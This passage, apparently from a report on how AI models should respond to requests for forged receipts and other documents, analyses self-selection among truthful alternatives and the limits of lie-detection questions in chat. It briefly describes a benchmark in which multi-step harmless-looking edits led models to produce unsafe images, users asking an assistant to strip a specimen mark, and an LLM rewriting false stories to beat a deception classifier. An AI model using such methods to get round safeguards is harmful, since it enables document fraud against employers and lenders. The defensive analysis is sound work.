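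A small study suggests that reading documents is a weak check against forgery. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar papers belonging to one consenting person. AI agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers to create three fictitious loan applicants. Three experienced underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing they were forged, and returned 132 judgements in total.

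Only 14 of those judgements (10.6%) contained a concern that Ren and colleagues could trace to the forgery. In two of the 14, the reviewer only asked for more information. In the other 12 (9.1%), the reviewer explicitly called the file suspicious for a valid reason. All 14 concerns were about numbers that didn't match, such as two different account numbers on one statement. Nobody identified a forgery by how it looked. When reviewers complained about a statement's appearance, the genuine original had the same features.

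Reviewers rarely raised valid concerns about the forgeries, even though the editing process had left mismatched numbers in many of the files and the researchers deliberately kept them. They raised a valid concern in 9 of 23 judgements where the mismatch was within a single file, and in 5 of 78 where they had to compare files to find it. They raised none on the 31 files with no mismatch. Replacing each number consistently would have removed every clue the reviewers used, though they might then have found others.

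The study can't establish a detection rate for the profession. It had only three reviewers, and one of them later corrected 18 judgements from suspicious to clear after reporting a labelling mistake. They received $25 or $30 for a task advertised as one to three hours, and even three hours allows only four minutes for each of the 45 files. None of the edits changed an amount, so none could produce totals that don't add up, as a raised salary might. The packages included no unaltered files, so nobody can calculate d′. The researchers work for Scam.ai, which benefits if human reviewers look unreliable, the same kind of commercial interest as in the pay-stub study.

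A study that did include genuine items found a similar weakness, although it tested ordinary people and photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real images of the kind people submit in small disputes, including receipts, and had six image generators each copy them. The 136 participants classified 64.8% of images correctly, but did no better than chance with the two strongest generators. Four AI models never called a real image fake, but caught on average only 5.9% of the fakes from one of those two generators. In signal detection terms, the models had a very high threshold for calling an image fake. The study also found that people and AI models mostly made different mistakes, so a relying party might catch more fakes by using both.

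Checking with the issuer is more promising because the quality of the forgery then hardly matters. A bank can confirm whether it issued a statement and what the balance was. Ren and colleagues recommend records that the issuer has confirmed, or account data that reaches the lender through a trusted channel, but they didn't test either. Tan and colleagues recommend combining human and AI review with a technical record of a file's origin, such as the C2PA standard's Content Credentials. That record helps only if the issuer attaches one, and a phone photo of a paper taxi receipt won't include one from the taxi firm.

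Issuer checks are most worthwhile when a lot of money is at stake. Suppose a check costs a lender £50 and always catches a forgery, preventing a £10,000 loss. It pays for itself when more than one application in 200 is false. Now suppose an employer spends £5 of staff time telephoning a taxi firm about a £40 fare. More than one claim in eight would have to be false for the call to be worthwhile, and the firm may not remember the ride. The employer might sensibly pay small claims unchecked and accept some losses, but those losses will grow if assistants make false receipts easier to get.

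Some relying parties cannot check a document. The victims of Operation False Witness could hardly have checked with the issuer, because the scammers were posing as the law firms and authorities they might have asked.

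## The case for offering a choice of truthful documents

An assistant that won't forge a taxi receipt must decide what to offer instead, and the best substitute depends on who is asking. A passenger who lost his receipt wants to be reimbursed, while a trainer wants an example for a slide. If the assistant asks why the user wants the receipt, it has to decide whether to believe the answer. It could instead offer several truthful documents and let the user pick one. Someone who never took a taxi could also pick one, but ideally none of them would be much use to him.

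Economists call this self-selection. When one side can't tell the members of a mixed group apart, it can offer them options that they value differently and sort them by their choices, without having to believe anything they say.

### How options can sort people

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, begins with the sceptics' problem. If people have little incentive to report the truth about themselves, an employer has to learn it some other way. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell which is which before hiring them. He pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* costs a less productive worker y* and a more productive one only y*/2. The employer's rule sorts them correctly if

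1 > 2 − y* (less productive workers don't bother)

2 − y*/2 > 1 (more productive workers do)

Both hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, a less productive worker ends up with 0.5 if he studies and 1 if he doesn't, while a more productive worker who studies ends up with 1.25. Education makes nobody more productive in this example, and it sorts the workers only because it costs the two groups different amounts.

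Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, have the uninformed side design the options, which is closer to the assistant's position. Their insurers can't distinguish careful customers from accident-prone ones. They sell full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price. If V is the value of a policy to a customer, the two groups choose different policies when

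V(full cover) ≥ V(partial cover) for accident-prone customers

V(partial cover) > V(full cover) for careful customers

Under the first condition, insurers must limit what the cheap policy covers, because accident-prone customers would also buy it if it covered too much. Careful customers therefore go without cover they would gladly buy at a fair price, and accident-prone customers gain nothing from this.

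For an assistant, let leaving with nothing have a value of zero. The choice works if

V(best document on offer) > 0 for honest users

V(every document on offer) ≤ 0 for fraudsters

Even if the second condition fails, offering the choice may still do some good if the truthful documents are worth much less to a fraudster than the forgery he wanted.

Neither paper discusses receipts or AI, so applying the theory here is an extrapolation. Nobody seems to have tested it with real users, and the payoffs below are invented.

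### The payoffs for a taxi receipt

Suppose a user asks for a receipt for a £40 taxi ride. Without asking why, the assistant offers to write one of three documents: a statement of the expense, dated today, for the claimant to sign; a receipt visibly marked as a specimen; or a letter asking the taxi firm for a duplicate.

The employer always reimburses a claim that has a receipt, and reimburses 90% of claims that have a signed statement instead. The taxi firm sends a duplicate receipt for 70% of real rides and never for invented ones. A statement takes £2 worth of trouble and a letter takes £3 worth. An employee caught with a false statement or a forged receipt loses £400 through discipline and repayment. The chance of being caught is 10% for a false statement, because the employer knows it has only the employee's word, and 2% for a forged receipt, which seems to need no checking. The slide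 is worth £20 to the trainer.

| Document | Honest claimant | Trainer | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic receipt in the taxi firm's name (not offered) | £32 | £20 | £32 |
| Signed statement, dated today | £34 | −£2 | −£6 |
| Letter asking for a duplicate | £25 | −£3 | −£3 |
| Marked specimen | £0 | £20 | £0 |

The realistic receipt is worth £32 to both the honest claimant and the fraudster, so a request for it can't be used to tell them apart. If the other three documents are offered instead, the honest claimant takes the statement, the trainer takes the specimen, and the fraudster's best option is to leave. The honest claimant is slightly better off with the statement than with the forged receipt, because an employer who discovered the forgery might punish him even though he took the ride.

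The statement is worth £40 more to the honest claimant than to the fraudster, entirely because the fraudster risks being caught (10% of £400). The £2 of trouble is the same for both. A longer form would therefore do little to separate them, just as education wouldn't separate Spence's workers if it were equally hard for all of them.

The letter is worth 78% as much to the honest claimant as the realistic receipt, but it is harder to abuse because the taxi firm can look for the ride in its own records. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, a truthful document that fraudsters couldn't use did better than a screening question if it was worth more than about 56% as much as the receipt.

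A user who answers a screening question by saying that the receipt is for training may get a convincing receipt. If the user is offered a choice of truthful documents instead, the same answer gets a receipt with "specimen" written across it, so a fraudster who has prepared a trainer's answer gets the same marked receipt as a real trainer.

### Statements that employers already accept

Many employers already have a form for lost receipts. The US Department of Defense tells travellers to ask the merchant for a duplicate first. If they can't reach the merchant or it refuses, they may in most cases submit a statement instead. The US Marine Corps' *Statement in Lieu of Lost/Destroyed/Missing Receipt* lists taxis, Uber and Lyft among the expenses it covers. The traveller certifies that he incurred the expense and acknowledges that someone may investigate his statement.

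On the University of Waterloo's *Missing Receipt Affidavit*, the claimant also explains why the original is missing and what he did to get it, and declares that he isn't claiming the money anywhere else. Some expense software, including Ramp's, has the same option. According to the company's help page *Reimbursement receipt affidavits*, a user whose employer allows it can select "I don't have a receipt", explain why, and sign a statement that the software attaches to the claim.

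A passenger who asks an assistant for a replacement receipt may not need one. If he doesn't know about his employer's form for missing receipts, telling him about it could help him more than writing a receipt would. These forms show that some large institutions will pay on a claimant's word, but not how many of the claimants' statements are true.

### True dates and reconstruction notices

Dates can work the same way. The assistant can put both the day of the event and the day of signing on the document, instead of asking when the event happened and deciding whether to believe the answer. When the parties to a March loan write the note in April, it can read "as of 3 March" and give 9 April as the signing date beside the signatures. The parties lose almost nothing by this, since they both know when they signed. The Marine Corps and Waterloo forms already have separate spaces for the two dates.

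Suppose a club secretary types up the minutes of a meeting three weeks late. The minutes are worth £10 to her whether they show only the meeting date or also the date she typed them. Another user is in a dispute and needs a reader to believe that a note existed before the dispute began. A note with only the earlier date is worth £500 to him, and one that also shows when he wrote it is worth £20. If the assistant always includes both dates, the secretary loses nothing and the other user loses £480. He may still take the £20 version, but its reader can see when he wrote it and judge it accordingly.

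An honest person in a dispute may also have had the conversation but written nothing down. Showing the true date on a note she writes now might reduce its value to her from £500 to £200. That is a real loss, but a reader has good reason to trust a late note less. In the US Tax Court case *Rembusch v. Commissioner*, a taxpayer relied on a "diary" for his 1973 and 1974 expenses. He had made the entries in 1976 or 1977, and failed to establish that he had any receipts or memoranda in front of him at the time. Someone who thought the entries dated from 1973 and 1974 would have trusted them far too much.

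The assistant can add a reconstruction notice, such as "Written from memory on 7 October to replace a lost receipt". Any reader then learns how the document came about, so it matters much less whether the user told the truth about who will read it, just as the second date makes the user's account of the timing matter less. The notice does little harm to an honest claimant whose employer accepts reconstructed records, but it makes the document useless to someone who needs the employer to think that the taxi firm wrote it.

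US tax law sometimes allows records of this kind. Under a regulation quoted in the US Tax Court's *Murray v. Commissioner*, a taxpayer who loses records through circumstances beyond his control, such as a fire, has a right to support a deduction by "reasonable reconstruction" of what he spent. In another case, the court allowed this for a Mr Prouse, whose portfolio of records had disappeared although he had taken reasonable care of it. The court contrasted him with a taxpayer who had lost his records when he left home after marital trouble, a circumstance it had not considered beyond that taxpayer's control. Under that rule, a passenger who simply mislaid his receipt might not qualify.

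### When the claimant signs a lie

A man who never took a taxi can still sign a statement saying that he did. In the example, he refuses to sign only if the chance of being caught is above 8.5% (34 ÷ 400). If the employer checks less and the chance falls to 5%, signing is worth £14 to him, so he signs. Deterring a larger claim takes more checking. For a £75 fare, the chance of being caught would have to be above about 16%.

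This may be why employers limit these statements. UMBC's *Sample Receipts*, a public Maryland university's page for travellers, rules out affidavits for any expense above $75 and warns that repeated use may lead to a review. The University of Cincinnati expects each person to submit three or fewer in a financial year. Such limits still let an honest passenger recover an occasional fare, but keep a liar from gaining much before somebody notices.

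US federal employees who try to defraud the government also risk much more than the fare. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Claiming Reimbursement* (2025), they forfeit the reimbursement and may face a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Those penalties could also apply to a forged receipt, so sorting people depends on whether a false statement is more likely to be discovered than a forged receipt. That depends on how often the employer checks.

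If the lie succeeds, the employer loses £40 either way, but it is better off with a false statement than a forged receipt. It knows that the claim rests on the claimant's word, so it can ask for a card record or phone the taxi firm. It can also count his statements, whereas a forged receipt goes unnoticed among genuine ones. If the lie comes out later, he can't blame a mistake by the taxi firm, because he signed the statement himself. The taxi firm also benefits, because nobody has put its name on a receipt it never issued.

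Signing may also deter some people from lying, as having to spell out the lie did in the die-rolling experiments on delegation. Employers seem to want the claimant to sign. According to Columbia University's *Adding a Missing Receipt Declaration to a Concur Expense Item*, only the person receiving the money can add the declaration, not a delegate who prepares the claim, and Cincinnati has a similar rule. An AI agent that files expenses should probably follow this rule too, by drafting the declaration and leaving the claimant to sign it. Otherwise, the claimant could say he never read it.

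### When only an original will do

Some employers won't reimburse certain expenses on the basis of a signed statement alone. UMBC never accepts one for lodging, and Columbia requires original receipts for flights, lodging and car hire. Purdue University's *Missing/Lost Receipts* sends travellers back to the hotel, airline or hire company for those expenses, and accepts a signed certification for most others. When a statement won't be accepted, the letter asking for a duplicate receipt is the only useful option. Hotels and airlines usually keep good records, so the letter will often work. It is less likely to work for a taxi hailed in the street and paid for in cash.

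Tax authorities can be stricter. The IRS's *Burden of proof* tells US taxpayers to keep adequate records or have enough evidence to support their own statement. For some kinds of expense, including entertainment, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) disallows deductions based on the taxpayer's unsupported testimony. A signed statement might therefore be enough for the employee to get his £40 back but not for a self-employed driver to prove a deduction.

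Strict rules also give honest people a reason to forge. Suppose the taxi passenger's employer pays only against receipts. The statement is then worth −£2 to him, the letter £25, and a realistic receipt from another tool £32. Even if the employer accepted statements, the forgery would leave him better off financially if more than 15% of statements were rejected. Many people would refuse to forge a receipt for an extra £7. Still, whether the choice works depends partly on the employer's rules, which the assistant can't change.

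Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that each customer can buy only one policy, which they admit is "objectionable". They defend the assumption for insurance because many policies pay nothing if the customer has another one. An assistant can't enforce a similar limit, because it can't tell whether the user has already opened another chatbot or a template website.

Competition can also undo the sorting in their model. When accident-prone customers are rare, a rival insurer can profitably offer a single policy that everyone prefers to the existing pair. If these customers were more common, paying for their accidents would make that policy unprofitable. A company whose chatbot writes realistic receipts for everyone doesn't have this limit, because employers pay for the fraud. It can attract both honest and dishonest users however common fraud becomes.

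### The weakness of specimens

The marked specimen is the weakest of the three options, because its only protection is a label. If a fraudster can remove the label with £1 worth of effort, the specimen is worth £31 to him rather than nothing, so he will choose what the trainer chooses.

Central banks have the same problem with pictures of banknotes, and they require more than a small label. The European Central Bank's *Images and reproduction rules* require the word "specimen" to run diagonally across a digital reproduction, for at least 75% of its length, and cap the resolution at 72 dots per inch. The European Central Bank (2013) also says, in a decision on banknote reproductions, that electronic ones can need technical measures to deter printing.

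Low resolution probably protects receipts less well than banknotes. A blurred banknote is useless in a shop, but employees often submit receipts as poor phone photos. An impossible date and a fare of £00.00 would help more, because someone who removed the label would still have to rewrite most of the receipt.

The user might also take the specimen and then ask the assistant to remove its mark. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that produce both text and images on prompts designed to lead to harmful content. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, produced something unsafe in 6.2% of tests that asked for text and 26.4% of those that asked for an image. The figure was 31.3% when the prompts built up a harmful image through a series of harmless-looking edits. The text and image tests used different scenarios and covered general harms, not documents specifically,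 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an assistant may be less dependable with an image of a specimen than with a written statement. The specimen would stay safe only if the assistant refused later requests to remove the mark.

A heavily marked specimen also isn't enough for every honest user. UMBC's sample receipts only need to show travellers what an itemised receipt looks like, so a mark across them would do no harm. But an accounts department that teaches staff to spot altered receipts may need examples without a mark that reveals the answer, and a company that builds detection software may need thousands of them. These users want the same realistic document as the fraudster, so offering a choice of documents won't separate them from him. The assistant would need some other reason to trust them, such as a verified account with their employer.

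## Can questions be designed so that false answers show?

Honest and dishonest users who want the same document can give the same innocent reason. Some psychologists and economists think well-designed questions can still expose a liar who is trying hard to sound honest.

### Judging answers without special questions

People are poor at spotting lies unaided. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results for 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

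Those rates imply a d′ of only about 0.2, where d′ measures how well a decision separates two groups. If 100 of 1,000 receipt requests were fraudulent, a judge with those rates would suspect 47 of the fraudsters and 351 of the 900 honest users. About 12% of those suspects would be fraudulent, compared with 10% of everyone who asked.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, pooled earlier studies to test whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because the signs are too faint. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, summarise the result as showing that people mostly use valid signs, and fail because those signs are weak. Hartwig and Bond also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, so honest users who explain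 themselves badly may be mistaken for liars.

Language models do about as well as people. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The models judged each statement under seven theories of deception, with and without passages from the research behind each theory. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of the statements truthful. If half the statements were lies, these rates give a d′ of about 0.24.

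Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% depending on the theory, but the share of statements the models accepted as true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. A developer who gave an assistant one of these theories would mostly be choosing how many people's statements it rejects. Levine created one of the seven theories but did not help build the theory-guided systems or calculate the results. Two of the four models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate and accepted the largest share of statements as true.

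Larger models may not solve this. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested several small models, which tended to answer "truthful" when given a simple prompt. Asking them to reason step by step pushed some of them towards "deceptive". Larger models lost most of the bias towards "deceptive" and again favoured "truthful", without a notable gain in accuracy. All of these models are much smaller than today's largest, so the result is only weak evidence about how those would perform.

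Classifiers trained on labelled lies and truths do better. Pfründer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 3,653 such models, which averaged 74.4% accuracy. If they make both kinds of error equally often, their d′ is about 1.3, slightly better than the 1.12 in the original receipt example. To build one for receipts, a developer would need many explanations from users already known to be honest or dishonest.

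### Telling a model to ask more

A developer can also tell the assistant to ask when it is unsure. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested this on 13 models with eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. One family told models to clarify unclear requests, and others told them to answer directly, refuse unsafe requests, or offer safe alternatives. Models asked for more information in 47.4% of responses under the clarifying prompts, compared with 32.3% under the other families.

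The clarifying prompts gave a d′ of 2.28, and the prompts to answer directly gave 2.46. This difference is not evidence against asking, because Gupta and Tanwisuth scored only the model's first response, and no user ever replied to a question. If a model answered an unsafe request with a question, they counted that as a miss.

For example, a model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 12% of safe ones has a d′ of 2.46. If it asks a question instead of refusing in four of every 100 unsafe cases, its d′ falls to 2.26, even if all four users give answers that lead to a refusal. The score also couldn't show whether a good story had persuaded the model to help.

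The results for the leading models are even less certain. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, because of the expense. The 28 requests that all the models shared included eight unsafe ones, so changing the decision on one of those eight would move the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. A small language model sorted the responses into types, and a human who checked 105 of the labels agreed with 68.6% of them. The experiment is good evidence that developers can make models ask more often, but it doesn't measure how useful the answers are.

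### Questions the liar did not expect

If the signs of lying are weak, an interviewer can try to strengthen them. Liars who expect an interview prepare answers, but only to the questions they foresee. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* explains that an honest person can answer an unexpected question from memory, while a liar has to invent something on the spot.

*Outsmarting the Liars*, a later review by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment, from 2009, in which researchers interviewed pairs of people separately about a restaurant lunch. Some pairs had eaten together and others only pretended they had, and all of them had time to prepare. The interviewer first asked predictable questions about what they did there. She then asked where the nearest diners sat and who finished eating first, and had each person sketch the room.

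The pairs' answers to the predictable questions matched about equally well whether or not they were lying. Their answers to the unexpected questions differed enough to classify up to 80% of pairs correctly as lying or truthful. But that required comparing two people's accounts, and an assistant usually has only one person's.

With a single person, an interviewer can ask for the same information twice in different forms. In another experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, 31 people collected a package from an "agent" and were then asked to describe and sketch where they got it. Sixteen of them lied about the location. Twelve of the 15 truth-tellers included the agent in their sketch, compared with two of the liars.

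Other studies measure how much detail people give. Warmelink and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions*, interviewed 43 liars and 43 truth-tellers about travel plans. Liars gave less detail than truth-tellers when asked unexpected questions, such as how they had planned the trip. CREST's *Interview Tactics*, a guide for security interviewers, reports a similar contrast from another study, in which liars gave more detail than truth-tellers about outcomes and less about process.

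More detail in a transcript doesn't necessarily help the person asking the questions. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, had 60 students run an errand across a campus and another 60 spend five minutes preparing to pretend they had. Ten trained interviewers asked each student five general questions, then five of one type, and finally decided whether the student was lying.

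| Type of the last five questions | Truth-tellers believed | Liars caught | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, easier to expect | 75% | 20% | −0.17 |
| How the student planned the errand | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Details of space and time | 75% | 55% | 0.80 |

Even the promising result in the last row was not clearly better than chance, and each row covers only 40 interviews. The students' own ratings are a bigger problem for the theory that the method works by making questions harder for liars in particular. Students found the unexpected questions harder to answer than the general ones, but the difficulty rose no more for liars than for truth-tellers.

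A separate group who read the transcripts did better when the questions were unexpected, especially questions about space and time. An assistant is more like these readers than the interviewers, because it sees only text and can't be distracted by nervous expressions.

A dispute over the wider literature concerns the same difference. A meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues found 71% accuracy for interviews designed to make lying harder, against 56% for standard ones. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, Levine and other critics objected that the 71% mixed human judgements with statistical classifications of coded transcripts. When the two were separated, accuracy was 62% for human judgements and 78% for statistical classifications. Reaching the higher figure requires somebody to code the answers and fit a rule using people already known to be lying or honest, which no developer has done for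 receipts.

### Details that somebody could check

The psychologist Galit Nahari and her colleagues have a theory that honest people and liars give different kinds of details. As Markowitz and Levine explain it, honest people want to clear themselves, so they mention things that someone could verify, such as a named witness or a card payment. Liars want to sound convincing without being caught, so they prefer details that nobody can check. An interviewer counts the checkable details without having to check them.

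*The Verifiability Approach* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) tested whether liars could beat the method if they knew about it. Mock criminals and innocent participants wrote statements, and the researchers warned half of them that someone would look at whether the details were checkable. The warning led truth-tellers, but not liars, to add more checkable details, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. This is unusual because explaining a test normally helps people cheat on it.

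The participants wrote their statements, which makes this experiment closer to a chat than most of the others. But honest people don't all have the same evidence. A passenger who booked through an app can give a booking reference, while one who hailed a taxi and paid cash may remember only the street. When Markowitz and Levine had models apply the theory, the models' accuracy was among the better results, but the theory also led them to classify only 32.2% of the statements as truthful.

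### Evidence the interviewer keeps back

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues developed a police interviewing method called strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer questions a suspect before revealing evidence he doesn't know she has. Suppose she has camera footage of his car from Sunday afternoon. She asks what he did on Sunday, then whether anyone drove his car, and only then mentions the footage. An innocent driver has little reason to hide the trip, while a guilty one tends to leave it out or deny it, and so contradicts the evidence.

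Vrij and colleagues report that in the 2006 experiment, interviewers trained in the method judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers. Those percentages match 35 and 23 correct judgements out of 41, so the groups were probably small. The gap is still much larger than the few percentage points people usually gain from learning the signs of lying. The trained interviewers could compare the answer with a fact, so they didn't have to rely on how the answer sounded.

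Airport security staff have tested passengers' accounts in a similar way, using a method called Controlled Cognitive Engagement. They hold a short, friendly conversation and ask unexpected questions about things a genuine passenger should know. Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, ran a randomised trial in international airports with mock passengers who had false stories. Staff using the method detected 66% of them, while staff who watched for suspicious behaviour detected fewer than 5%.

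Parkhouse and Ormerod call the method arguably one of the most successful practical ways to detect deception, though Ormerod helped to develop it. The rival method also performed so badly that almost any other would have done better. Still, the trial used working security staff and few of the passengers were lying, which makes it stronger evidence than most laboratory experiments with students.

### Questions that presume a problem

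An interviewer can also word a question so that fewer people give a false answer, instead of looking for differences between false and true answers as the methods above do. Minson and colleagues compared three wordings: one presumed a problem ("What problems has the car had?"), one presumed no problem, and one was general. People disclosed more unwelcome facts when the question presumed a problem, both in reports of their own behaviour at work and in face-to-face job interviews. The researchers attribute this to the question making the asker seem assertive and well informed.

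An assistant asked to make a taxi receipt could ask, "Which of these details did the taxi firm not supply?" A dishonest user would then have to admit that some details came from elsewhere or make a definite false claim. If the assistant instead asked, "These details are all from the taxi firm, aren't they?", he would only have to agree.

An honest passenger would also have to admit that the firm supplied none of the details. His admission shows that the receipt would be fabricated, but not whether he took the taxi. The wording therefore helps the assistant choose the right document more than it helps identify fraudsters. A question that presumed there was no ride might identify them, but it would accuse 900 honest users along with the 100 fraudsters.

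### Questionnaires with a hidden rule

In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (2012), the economists Glazer and Rubinstein consider liars who have a limited ability to work out what the listener wants. The listener announces the conditions that an acceptable account must meet. If a speaker's true account fails, he gets hints about what to change from the conditions it breaks. Whether he finds an acceptable lie therefore depends partly on how the listener frames the conditions.

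*Complex Questionnaires* (2014) models applicants who can detect only fairly simple patterns in the accepted answers. It shows that, with a complex enough questionnaire, a decision-maker can respond correctly to everyone who tells the truth and leave a dishonest applicant almost no chance of success.

In an invented example simpler than their model, an expenses office wants to pay only people who took a taxi, but never asks about the taxi directly. It asks each claimant whether he lives outside the city and whether he claimed expenses last month. It then asks whether an odd number of these three statements are true: I took a taxi, I live outside the city, I claimed expenses last month.

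| Lives outside the city | Claimed last month | True third answer if he took the taxi | True third answer if he did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

The office accepts the combinations in the first three columns. Each question is answered "yes" in half of them and "no" in the other half, so neither answer is right on its own. Looking at two questions at a time doesn't help either, because every pair of answers appears once. Someone who doesn't know the rule and guesses the third answer passes half the time. With ten unrelated sets like this, he passes all of them about once in a thousand attempts.

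An honest claimant only has to answer truthfully and doesn't need to understand the rule, which is an advantage over a question so obscure that honest people don't know what it means. But honest people make mistakes, and counting true statements is tedious. If they get 5% of the sets wrong, only about 60% pass all ten sets. With three sets, 86% pass, but so do 12.5% of guessers.

The larger difficulty is that the man who took no taxi knows he is supposed to have taken one, so he can answer every question as an honest passenger would. Complexity defeats a liar who doesn't know what kind of person the questioner is looking for, but in taxi claims that is obvious. The approach is more promising where approval depends on a combination of facts that is hard to guess, as it might for a loan. Even there, someone who passes once can share his answers with everyone else.

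### The same methods in a text chat

None of these experiments took place in an ordinary conversation with an assistant. In such a conversation, the user has time to think, can start again, and may have another AI to help. The assistant usually has nothing to compare the user's answers with.

| Method | What it relies on in person | What happens in an ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected questions | The liar must answer at once | He can think, search the web or ask another AI |
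| Checkable details | The liar fears that somebody will check | He can invent a reference number if nobody will |
| Withheld evidence | The interviewer knows more than the liar realises | The assistant often knows only what he typed |
| Airport interview | The passenger is present and can't easily start again | An unidentified user can open a new conversation |
| Presuming a problem | The person asking seems well informed | The impression fades once he knows that everyone gets the question |
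| Hidden rule | The liar can't work out which answers pass | He can imitate an honest user or reuse accepted answers |

Questions designed to make lying harder lose much of their effect when people have time to think. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told their stories in reverse order, which takes more mental effort. Observers recognised 60% of the lies told in reverse order, compared with 42% of those told in normal order. Someone typing in a chat window can write the story forwards, rearrange it and send it an hour later. They can also reread their earlier answers, so repeating a question barely tests their memory.

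An assistant might instead measure how long the user takes to answer. *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies* combines unexpected questions with measures of delays and errors in spoken answers, and Parkhouse and Ormerod mention research that tracked mouse movements. In a chat, a long pause could mean that the user is inventing a ride, but he could also be looking for the booking email, writing in a second language or doing something else.

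A person who can restart a conversation can learn to expect questions that were meant to be unexpected. Vrij and colleagues argue that the method should be immune to countermeasures because, by definition, the liar hasn't prepared for the question. That is reasonable for one interview, but an assistant that speaks to the same person repeatedly would have to keep changing its questions. If it picks one at random from a list of 20, a fraudster who has prepared for five has a 25% chance of getting one of them each time. He can open new conversations until he does, which takes four attempts on average.

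A requester can use another AI to do most of the remaining work of disguising a false answer. Pfründer and colleagues tested rewriting against a classifier that separated true personal stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, each rewrote stories to change the classifier's verdict, with up to ten attempts and a view of its confidence after each one. People got 52.7% of the invented stories classified as true, and the model got 90.6%.

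A fraudster using a chat assistant wouldn't normally see a confidence score, so his success rate would probably be below 90.6%. The researchers also tested only one classifier and chose stories that it had classified confidently. But when they asked the model only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the invented stories passed after one rewrite. A user who asks an AI to tidy up his English might get the same benefit without intending to.

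The same AI rewriting is unlikely to make honest users' answers sound false. Even when Pfründer and colleagues told the model to make true stories sound false, it succeeded only 4.2% of the time. They attribute this to the model's tendency to make almost any text sound more truthful. If honest and fraudulent users both let an AI draft their answers, those answers will sound equally truthful to the assistant.

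Presuming a problem works better under these conditions than most of the other methods, at least on a first attempt. It doesn't depend on speed or surprise, and an unprepared fraudster may not think to ask another AI about a simple question. None of the methods helps much against a prepared fraudster if the assistant judges only how plausible his answer is.

### Checking an answer against a record

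An assistant can detect false answers if it has a record to compare them with. Suppose an employer builds an assistant into its expenses system and lets it see payments on company cards. The assistant asks the employee for the date and fare, then looks for a matching payment to a taxi firm. Suppose also that 90% of 900 honest users paid by card and give the right details, while two of 100 fraudsters happen to name a payment that exists.

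The assistant then accepts 810 honest claims and two false ones. If accepting a false claim again does five times as much harm as accepting an honest one does good, the net benefit is 800, compared with 505 for the original screening question. The check has a d′ of about 3.3. Learning how it works helps a fraudster much less than learning the answer to an ordinary question, because he can't add a payment to the record by describing it well.

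The order in which the assistant asks questions and reveals evidence matters, as it does in a police interview. If the assistant first says that it can see a £40 payment on 3 September and asks whether that was the ride, anyone can say yes. If it asks for the date and fare before mentioning the record, a user who didn't take a ride has to guess.

An accurate record can also mislead. An employee might pass off a private taxi ride as a business trip, and the card payment would match. If 30 of the 100 fraudsters could do this, the net result would fall to 660. The 90 honest users who paid cash or misremembered the details would also fail the check. With these numbers, 52% of the people without a match are fraudulent, so refusing them all would turn away nearly as many honest people as dishonest ones. The assistant could offer them a signed statement instead.

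When the payment matches, the employee may not need a receipt in the taxi firm's name. The assistant can attach the card record to the employee's own note of the ride, and the finance department will know where each came from.

A file the user uploads is weaker evidence than the employer's own record, because the user chose it and may have altered it. Comparing it with the user's answer can still expose a careless lie. For example, someone might ask the assistant to correct a pay stub from 32 hours to 37 but upload a timesheet that adds up to 32. If the assistant points out the mismatch, the user can change the timesheet and try again. A file with the issuer's digital signature is harder to alter without detection, and a direct query to the payroll system is better still.

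Plausibility checks are weaker than either. An assistant can notice that £40 is a strange fare for a very short ride, or that a date doesn't exist. These checks will catch some people who haven't thought about their answers, along with honest people who mistyped them. A fraudster can look up an ordinary fare and a real date faster than an honest passenger can find out what he paid.

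## What happened when pharmacies, banks and clinicians relied on questions

A man who asks an assistant for his fifth false receipt knows its questions far better than a passenger who asks once. If that knowledge makes screening questions useless, they should also fail when pharmacies, online prescribers, banks and clinicians question people who may have a reason to lie.

Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these questions separated honest people from dishonest ones each year after it was introduced. The evidence comes from interviews, undercover visits, complaints about banks, and experiments that tell some participants about a test before they take it. It is better evidence of whether people learn how to answer than of how fast they learn.

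### Codeine over the counter

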